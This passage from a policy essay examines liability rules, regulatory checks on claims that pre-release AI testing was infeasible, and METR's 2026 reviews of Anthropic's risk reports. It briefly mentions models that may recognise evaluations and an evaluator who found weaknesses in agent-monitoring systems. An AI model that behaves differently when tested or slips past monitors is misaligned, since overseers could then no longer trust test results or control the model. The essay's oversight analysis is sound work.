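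The smaller developer is far below both thresholds. Its expected loss is $90,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $4 million on Test A, even if somebody lends it the money.

### How a lower standard can produce more care

Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, reach a surprising conclusion about firms like this. A court can get more care from them by demanding less. A firm will meet a standard of care s if

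C(s) ≤ C(x) + p(x) × A

A firm with few assets has little to lose by ignoring a standard of care, so it will ignore any standard that is expensive to meet. The best standard for such a firm is the highest one that it will meet.

The smaller developer could buy the $13,000 package of automated tests and 335 sessions with human testers for $80,000 in total. Suppose that this testing would lower the chance of harm from 3% to 2.9%, and that the developer would buy no tests if it ignored the standard.

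| Spending the court requires | Developer's expected loss if it ignores the standard | What the developer does | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $90,000 | runs the tests | $17.4 million |
| $100,000 | $90,000 | skips them | $18 million |
| $4 million | $90,000 | skips them | $18 million |

The $80,000 standard prevents $600,000 of expected harm, while the $4 million standard prevents none. Victims can't sue a developer that has met the lower standard, but they give up little, because if they had sued under the higher one, the developer's assets would have covered only half a cent of each dollar they lost.

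The effect can be much larger. Under Ganuza and Gomez's illustrative formulas, a firm with $4 million in assets that could do $40 million of damage leaves a 25% chance of harm under the ordinary standard and about 9% under the reduced one. With the same formulas, the ordinary standard works without reduction if the firm's assets are more than about 37% of the possible harm.

This is less leniency than the moral argument for excuse would support. A developer that spent nothing would still be negligent, even if it proved that it couldn't pay for Test A.

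### What the model assumes

Ganuza and Gomez's rule works only if courts know the firm's assets and the firm can't change them. They admit that the rule would otherwise encourage people to run risky businesses with fewer assets. They think it suits everyday activities such as cycling, because people don't reduce their assets to cycle carelessly. An AI company, however, can easily limit the assets at risk by setting up a subsidiary with $3 million in the bank.

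The developer must also expect to pay for the whole harm if it skips the required tests. If victims have to prove that those tests would have prevented the harm, the developer has too little incentive to meet the $80,000 standard, because the tests would have prevented only one harm in 30.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort, such as watching the road, and costs no money. Testing does cost money, but the difference matters mostly under strict liability. Miceli and Segerson explain that a firm that spends a dollar on care has one dollar less to lose in a lawsuit, so care is in effect slightly cheaper for it. A firm with limited assets may even spend too much on care, but at a 3% chance of harm the discount is only three cents on the dollar. Ganuza and Gomez's result holds whether care requires money or effort.

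A court may also have to set one standard for developers of every size. If the standard requires $4 million of testing, each large developer prevents $6 million of expected harm, a net gain of $2 million, and small developers do no testing. If it requires $80,000, every developer produces a net gain of $520,000. The lower standard produces a larger total net gain if there are at least three small developers for each large one. Ganuza and Gomez find that the best general standard depends on how wealth is distributed, and that a richer population can need a lower standard than a poorer one.

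Most importantly, the model assumes that the firm will go ahead with its activity. A court that hears the case after an accident has little choice but to assume the same, but a regulator that can stop a release doesn't have to accept $80,000 worth of care. It can require the smaller developer to find $4 million or not release its AI system.

### Insurance, minimum capital and strict liability

A legislature could instead make sure that every developer has enough money at stake, for example by requiring insurance. For a policy covering the full $600 million, an insurer would have to charge at least $18 million if the developer had skipped Test A and at least $12 million if the developer had run it. The developer would save $6 million in premiums by spending $4 million on the test.

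Test A reduces the premium by 1% of the amount insured, so it pays for itself only if the policy covers at least $400 million. To offer this discount, the insurer has to know which developers have tested their models. If it charges every developer the same premium, insurance removes what little reason they had to test.

Another way is to require a minimum amount of capital. To make Test A worthwhile, the minimum would have to be about $134 million under negligence or $392 million under strict liability. Either figure would exclude the smaller developer and nearly every volunteer project. Compulsory insurance might exclude them too, since a company with $3 million can't easily pay a $12 million premium. But investors who believed in the product could pay it, and the premium would reflect a cost that the developer would otherwise leave to its victims.

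A legislature could also make a company's lenders liable. According to Ganuza and Gomez, economists disagree about whether this helps. Some think it would lead lenders to insist on more care. But Pitchford found in 1995 that lenders would charge more for loans, so the company would have less to gain from avoiding an accident, and accidents would become more likely.

Weil prefers strict liability, at least for some harms to outsiders. Developers that had to pay for all the harm they caused would have a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, including those a court would never think to require. This argument is strong where developers can pay, but strict liability would have almost no effect on the smaller developer, which would buy the $80,000 tests only if they cut the chance of harm from 3% to about 0.3%. Under negligence, it would buy them simply because the court required them.

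Ramakrishnan applies the same point to much larger companies. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer choice might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, and the company's lawyers could use that possibility to argue for better testing.

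### When the largest developers can't pay either

In November 2026 Anthropic amended the document it had filed to sell shares to the public. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other groups, Anthropic warned that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. The groups are suing Anthropic, so they have an interest in quoting its most alarming statements. Companies also list remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that a disaster is likely. But if the warning is accurate, requiring insurance would not enable even the richest developer to pay for the worst harms.

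Companies in other industries have faced liabilities they could not pay. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, went bankrupt with potential liabilities of at least $40 trillion. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* describes a plan approved by a bankruptcy court under which some people who had become addicted might have received only $3,500.

Suppose a company has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. Removing that danger would be worth $50 billion, but the company would spend at most $500 million on precautions to avoid bankruptcy. Lowering the standard to what the company will meet would excuse one of the world's richest companies from the remaining precautions because it could do more damage than it could pay for, which would be a strange result. A legislature that wanted the remaining precautions would have to require them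 before release.

Liability can make a company in trouble more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused a harm it can't pay for and is waiting for the trial. It may rush out another risky model, hoping to earn enough to survive. If the gamble fails, the developer is no worse off, because it was going to lose everything anyway.

### Reasons not to look

The risk that a bad test result will help victims in court can outweigh everything a developer would save by testing. Suppose victims have a 50% chance of winning against the larger developer if it skips Test A, and an 80% chance if it has the results. Without the test, the developer can expect to pay $9 million in compensation. Running the test costs $4 million and reduces the chance of harm by a third, but it raises the expected compensation to $9.6 million.

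Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI because the companies that build the models employ so many of the people able to study the risks. Liability may also affect how they release their models. A developer that hosts a model can keep records showing that a criminal used it. If the developer publishes the weights instead, victims may never prove which model the criminal used. The developer therefore has a legal reason to publish the weights, although doing so makes misuse easier.

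Excusing developers who can't pay would not solve this problem. The larger developer couldn't use the excuse, so it would have as much reason as before to avoid damaging evidence. Small developers could have even more reason to avoid it. If one ran the $13,000 package and found a warning sign, a court would expect it to investigate further or delay the release. A developer that had run no tests could say that it knew of no danger and couldn't afford to look for one.

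The lower standard that Ganuza and Gomez propose is better in this respect, because a developer has to run some tests to benefit from it. A court could protect a small developer from claims about tests it couldn't afford, as long as the developer ran the ones it could afford and disclosed the results. The protection should end if the developer finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway. Otherwise, a developer could spend $80,000 on tests, ignore a danger they revealed, and still be protected.

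Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures penalize the failure to investigate. A developer that negligently injured someone could owe additional damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if their company had not hired such evaluators. Personal liability might deter directors even at a company with few assets, but additional damages would do little to deter a developer that had $3 million and already owed $600 million. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate the risks of their models before anyone is hurt.

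## How a regulator could check a claim that testing was infeasible

If the law required developers to test their models before release, some would ask for exceptions on the grounds that testing was infeasible, and a regulator would have to check that claim. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's own budgets, logs and e-mails. No regulator has a full procedure for checking such a claim about an AI model, but regulators in other fields already carry out most of the steps.

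### Seven steps

| Step | What the regulator does | Who already does something similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | makes the developer choose among disproportionate cost, inability to pay, lack of time and technical infeasibility | OSHA, which treats technical and economic feasibility separately; the fourfold choice is a proposal |
| 2. Date | fixes the date at which to judge the claim | courts in product liability cases |
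| 3. Tests | lists the tests available on that date | HSE, for physical safety measures |
| 4. Prices | asks independent evaluators what each test would have cost | OSHA, for whole industries; using AI evaluators is a proposal |
| 5. Results | estimates what each test would have revealed | nobody as a routine; a proposal |
| 6. Comparison | sets the cost against the harm avoided | HSE and ONR |
| 7. Finances | examines what the firm could pay, if the law allows it | the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), when it sets penalties |

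A regulator would check the developer's finances last. If it checked them first, it might excuse a developer with little money from a $4 million test without finding out that a $13,000 test would have caught the fault.

A developer may make several claims, but it should have to support each with its own evidence. Some claims also undermine each other. For example, a developer can't easily argue both that no known method could have found the fault and that it turned down a quote for finding it because the price was too high.

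The most sensible date for pricing a test is the last day the developer could have run it before exposing anyone to the model. Suppose a company drops a test from its budget in January and releases the model in June, and the test's price halves in between. The June price is the relevant one, because the company could have reversed its decision. For a hosted model, the regulator can repeat the assessment for later dates.

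The list of tests should include smaller and cheaper versions, because a developer that compares only the full test with no test at all makes the choice look harder than it was. A regulator could start with the developer's own stated doubts. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. For each such admission, the regulator could ask which test would have reduced the doubt and what it would have cost.

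### Prices, and how far to trust them

Developers know their costs best but have a reason to overstate them. Regulators' own forecasts can also be too high. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the forecast costs of 28 regulations with later estimates of their actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of them and too low for only three.

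For EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the price of removing a ton of a pollutant, were often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. Agencies overestimated total costs largely because they misjudged quantities, such as how much pollution firms would remove. New technology also made some rules cheaper than expected, especially rules that used economic incentives.

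Harrington revisited the question in 2006 using 61 rules and found that agencies tended to overestimate both benefits and costs, so the ratio between them showed no clear bias. EPA economists who studied five rules in detail in 2014 had trouble getting enough cost data from firms. These samples are small and include only rules that somebody happened to study afterward, so a regulator can't use them to justify cutting every developer's cost estimate in half.

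A regulator could ask for the unit price and the quantity separately. Suppose a developer estimates that expert red-teaming would cost $2 million, for 10,000 sessions at $200 each. An independent evaluator might agree that $200 is a fair price but show that 2,500 well-chosen sessions would reveal about as much, which would reduce the cost to $500,000.

A regulator also has to decide how much of a shared cost to assign to one release. HSE spreads costs over the years in which a safety measure is useful. If a simulated hospital costs $900,000 to build and $100,000 to use for each release, its first use seems to cost $1 million, but the average over five releases is $280,000. HSE also deducts any savings the measure brings the company. It discounts future costs and benefits too, but this matters little for a model used for only a year or two.

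An evaluator that hopes to run the test may quote too low a price to win the work, and one that is friendly with the developer may quote too high. The regulator could send the same written specification to three evaluators and pay one of them for the estimate alone, on condition that it doesn't run the test.

### What each test would have revealed

A regulator needs a common unit to compare different kinds of tests. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit of reassuring evidence halves the odds that the model is the riskier of two candidates. A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts provides about 3.8 bits if the risky model causes harm once in 100 runs, 0.4 bits if once in 1,000, and 0.004 bits if once in 100,000. In Kaur's illustrative example, a campaign by skilled attackers provides 3.2 bits if it fails.

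Dividing by the price gives the evidence per dollar. At $2 a prompt, AdvBench yields about 3.6 bits per $1,000 for the most common of these faults and 0.004 for the rarest. If the campaign cost $50,000 and could distinguish the models that well, it would yield 0.06 bits per $1,000, much less than AdvBench for the common fault but more than ten times as much for the rare one. A developer could do this calculation before running a test and file it in advance, so the regulator would not have to reconstruct it after an accident.

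A single failure in old test logs may not prove recklessness. Suppose a risky model would fail one run in 100 and an acceptable model one in 200. One failure in 520 runs is then evidence that the model is acceptable, because a risky one would probably have failed about five times. But if the model gave working instructions for a weapon, one reproducible case shows that it can provide them, and the failure rate matters much less.

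Knowing about the accident distorts judgment further. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged in advance thought the precaution worthwhile, but 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not taking it.

A regulator could reduce this bias by giving evaluators the model's documentation as it stood before release and asking which tests they would run, without mentioning the accident. That won't work if the accident was on the news. The regulator could then mix the case with several others, or rely more heavily on lists that the developer's staff wrote at the time.

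### Records that would settle a claim

The most useful record is probably a list of the tests that staff proposed and managers refused, which an ALARP assessment would also need. Kierans and colleagues recommend that the main voluntary American framework for managing AI risk require "transparent documentation of risk trade-off decisions and their rationale".

Spending records show what the developer bought instead of testing. A company that said it couldn't afford $400,000 for red-teaming in the same quarter that it spent $2 million on advertising chose advertising over testing. Computing logs can confirm that tests took place, and when. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from research that makes models more capable is harder,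 so a cloud company's log could confirm 100,000 runs but not their purpose.

In a dispute over red-teaming, the regulator should find out how many serious faults the attackers were still finding when they stopped. If the first $10,000 of work exposed 12, the second $10,000 exposed five and the third exposed one, stopping was reasonable. If each $10,000 was still exposing about a dozen, the next $10,000 would almost certainly have been worth spending. Outside quotes and past exercises would help to establish the price of more testing. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. At $200 an hour, that work would cost about $24,000.

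Coverage is easier to check, because the regulator can compare the test prompts with what people asked during a trial. Suppose a fifth of the medicines chatbot's trial users wrote in Spanish, the team tested it only in English, and translating the prompts would have cost $3,000. The regulator would not need to examine the team's finances to reject its claim that wider coverage was infeasible.

A developer that claims an interpretability audit wasn't possible at the time would have to show whether a tool existed for its model or a similar one, whether it could have hired anyone able to use the tool, and how well the tool had found planted faults by then. A regulator may find evidence against the claim in the developer's internal records. If the company's engineers used the same tool to find out why the model wrote poor code, the company can't plausibly claim that nobody there could have used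 it to look for dangerous behavior.

### Why not require a fixed share of spending?

A simpler approach is to make developers spend a set share of their resources on safety. Gan gives two examples. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that, over the next four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to keeping superintelligent AI under control. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

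The share of its resources that a developer spends on safety is a poor way to judge a feasibility claim because it measures what the developer spent, not what it learned. A company that spent $140 million on training and $28 million on safety would meet a 20% target whether or not it had run the $4 million Test A. The smaller developer in the invented case could spend a third of everything it owns and still cover only a quarter of the test's price. The share also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. If the first company doubled its training budget, Test A would fall from 2.9% of that budget to 1.4%, although the test would be the same.

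A developer could also count most of its ordinary product development as safety work, because teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Even a simple pledge is hard to verify from outside the company. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it had been promised.

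Defenders of fixed shares reply that setting a number in advance avoids arguments over each test and protects research whose value nobody can estimate beforehand. Gan's model of a single AI company partly supports them. In the model, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how safety research works is only slightly worse, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. A constant share also amounts to more each year as computing power grows. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and devoting more resources to safety, especially early on, lowers it to 51%. Those figures are based on assumptions about the risk, not measurements.

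This is a reasonable argument for funding safety research in general, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular developer should have run a particular test. The regulator could still use the ratio of safety spending to training cost to choose whom to investigate, such as a developer that spent $140 million on training and $50,000 on testing.

### How the EPA checks inability to pay

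When a company that has broken environmental law says it can't afford the penalty, EPA staff can use a computer model called ABEL. They enter several years of the company's tax returns. The model compares the company's debts with its income and assets, projects its cash flow over the next few years, and estimates the likelihood that the company can pay a given sum. Similar models, INDIPAY and MUNIPAY, cover individuals and local governments.

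If ABEL, the EPA's financial model, indicates that a company can pay a penalty, that usually settles the matter. If it indicates that the company can't, an analyst looks for money the model may have missed, such as unusually high pay for the owners or property the business doesn't need. The company must raise the issue and hand over its records, or the EPA can treat the claim as waived. A company that is short of money may get a smaller penalty or more time to pay, but the EPA can still seek a penalty that would put a company out of business.

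Inability to pay does not excuse a company from obeying the law. The EPA considers ability to pay when it sets the penalty, after it has decided that the company broke the rules. An AI regulator that copied the EPA's models would learn how much a developer could pay, but it would need a separate law to accept a lack of money as a reason for skipping a test.

Tax returns are a poor guide to what an AI start-up can afford, because it may have lost money every year and still be able to raise $50 million next month. The regulator would need to see investors' commitments, free computing credits and the finances of any parent company or major shareholder. It should also ask whether the developer tried to raise money for the test, since written refusals from three investors are better evidence than an empty bank account.

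### METR's year at Anthropic

The evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting several times in 2026, with increasing access. By the autumn it was working with many of the records needed to check whether Anthropic had the resources to run more tests, although METR was not checking this.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and did not think the company's February report adequately supported this conclusion. So outsiders can find a gap in a developer's argument even when they can't measure the danger themselves.

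Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the August report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

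METR published a much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they saw test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. At $200 an hour, the work would have cost roughly $220,000.

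METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In August, Anthropic had said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that the company had passed that factor. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

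METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A regulator checking a feasibility claim should therefore ask for the private version of every document, because a developer's published reason for skipping a test may be neater than the one its staff wrote down.

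Readers outside Anthropic still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

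Other questions remained open even for the investigators, who did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Their estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

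Some parts of a feasibility claim would be easier to check than the questions METR faced, because an invoice or a refused budget request has few possible interpretations. But judging whether a test that nobody ran would have found the fault is as hard as answering those questions, and a regulator would need more than access to do it.

### Secrets, tricks and too few inspectors

METR was at Anthropic by invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company, and quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, but it gets free use of the models. METR's access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff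 would have nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that the company would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic could withdraw the invitation. A regulator with legal powers would not depend on a developer's goodwill, and it could hire METR or a competitor to do the technical work. Outside evaluators can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. If a regulator knew what four companies had paid for similar tests, it would notice if a fifth quoted three times as much.

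Trade secrets are a reason to limit what the regulator publishes but not what it sees. Like METR, it could publish its conclusion and state whether that conclusion depends on withheld evidence. Developers will worry about leaks, and they have some reason to. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

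A developer can most easily evade this check by never asking what a test costs, so that no record of a refusal exists. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster that describes the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A regulator can treat a missing record as evidence against the developer. It can also count the assets of the whole corporate group, as California's law does with revenue. If a developer spends its money on training first and then reports that nothing is left for testing, it should have to show when it first asked for a price.

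Staff shortages are harder to solve. If every claim took as much work as METR's investigation, about 1,100 hours, ten examiners each working 1,800 hours a year could decide only 16 claims annually. That might be enough for the handful of companies that train the most capable models, but not for the thousands of firms that adapt them. Money for evaluators exists, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but a regulator paying public salaries would compete with METR and the developers for the same people. The regulator could charge developers for the examination, as British nuclear inspectors do, and reserve full investigations for expensive tests and dangerous models. If a firm had skipped the $13,000 package, the regulator could reject its claim the same day.

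### Answers between yes and no

Besides excusing a developer or banning its model, a regulator can allow a limited release, for example to 1,000 supervised users, and raise the limit as test results arrive. To guard against misuse, the developer would also have to check who its users are.

A regulator could also let the developer test later, by a fixed date. The US Food and Drug Administration approves some drugs early on condition that the manufacturer completes further trials. Some manufacturers fell years behind, and since 2022 the agency has been able to require that a trial be under way before it approves the drug. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) similarly registers some pesticides before it has all the data. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that the EPA could not reliably track whether manufacturers had sent the missing data on time.

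Permission to release an AI model should expire automatically if the test results don't arrive by the deadline. Otherwise, an overworked regulator would have to notice the missed deadline and then take the product away from people who rely on it.

Developers could also share tests. European chemicals law requires companies that register the same substance to share the results of animal tests and divide the cost. Many small AI firms adapt the same few open models, so they could jointly pay for one thorough test of the original model and then test only their own changes. But a fault the shared test missed would be in all their products.

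A public fund could pay to test commercial products as well as free research models if it got its money back once sales passed a certain level. Otherwise, taxpayers would pay to test products whose profits went to investors.

### The smaller developer applies

Suppose the smaller developer asks for an exemption three months before its planned release. It calls Test A "infeasible" in its letter and encloses bank statements showing $3 million. The regulator sends the letter back and asks which claim the developer is making. The developer answers that the test costs more than it is worth and that the company can't afford it anyway.

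The regulator judges the claim as of the planned release date. The list of tests contains Test A, the $13,000 package of automated tests, and an $80,000 version that adds sessions with human testers. The developer has run none of them, so the regulator tells it to run the $80,000 version while the examination continues.

The developer puts the cost of Test A at $7 million. Three evaluators quote between $3.6 million and $4.4 million for the same specification, including repairs. The developer's figure includes $3 million for sales that the delay would only postpone, so the regulator subtracts that amount and settles on a cost of $4 million.

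The evaluators disagree more about the benefit. They estimate that Test A would lower the chance of the $600 million harm by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, which would prevent $4.2 million to $9 million of expected harm. The test would cost more than the expected harm it prevents only if the highest quote and the lowest benefit were both correct, and then by just $200,000. The regulator therefore rejects the claim of disproportionate cost.

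Under a rule like ALARP, the examination would end here, and the developer would have to find the money or withhold the model. Suppose instead that the statute lets a firm's finances affect how and when it tests, but not whether it tests. The regulator then examines the developer's finances and finds no parent company, no unusual payments to the founders, and letters from investors who declined to pay for the test. The developer could spend only about $1 million without closing, so its claim that it can't pay is true.

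Five other firms have adapted the same open model. The evaluators say $3 million of Test A's price is for examining the original model and $1 million is for examining this developer's changes. If all six firms split the $3 million, each would pay $500,000. A public fund agrees to pay half of the $1 million. The developer's share would then be $1 million in total, which it can afford.

The regulator allows a release to 1% of the planned users for nine months, provided the $80,000 tests reveal nothing serious. If harm grows in proportion to use, this cuts the expected harm from $18 million to less than $180,000. To limit misuse, the developer must also verify its users' identities and block requests for help with hacking. The permission then expires unless the results of Test A have arrived and the developer has made the repairs.

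The developer hosts the model on its own computers, so it can switch the model off if it misses the deadline. If it had planned to publish the weights, the regulator would have had to refuse any release before the test, because the developer could not recall the copies if the model then failed.
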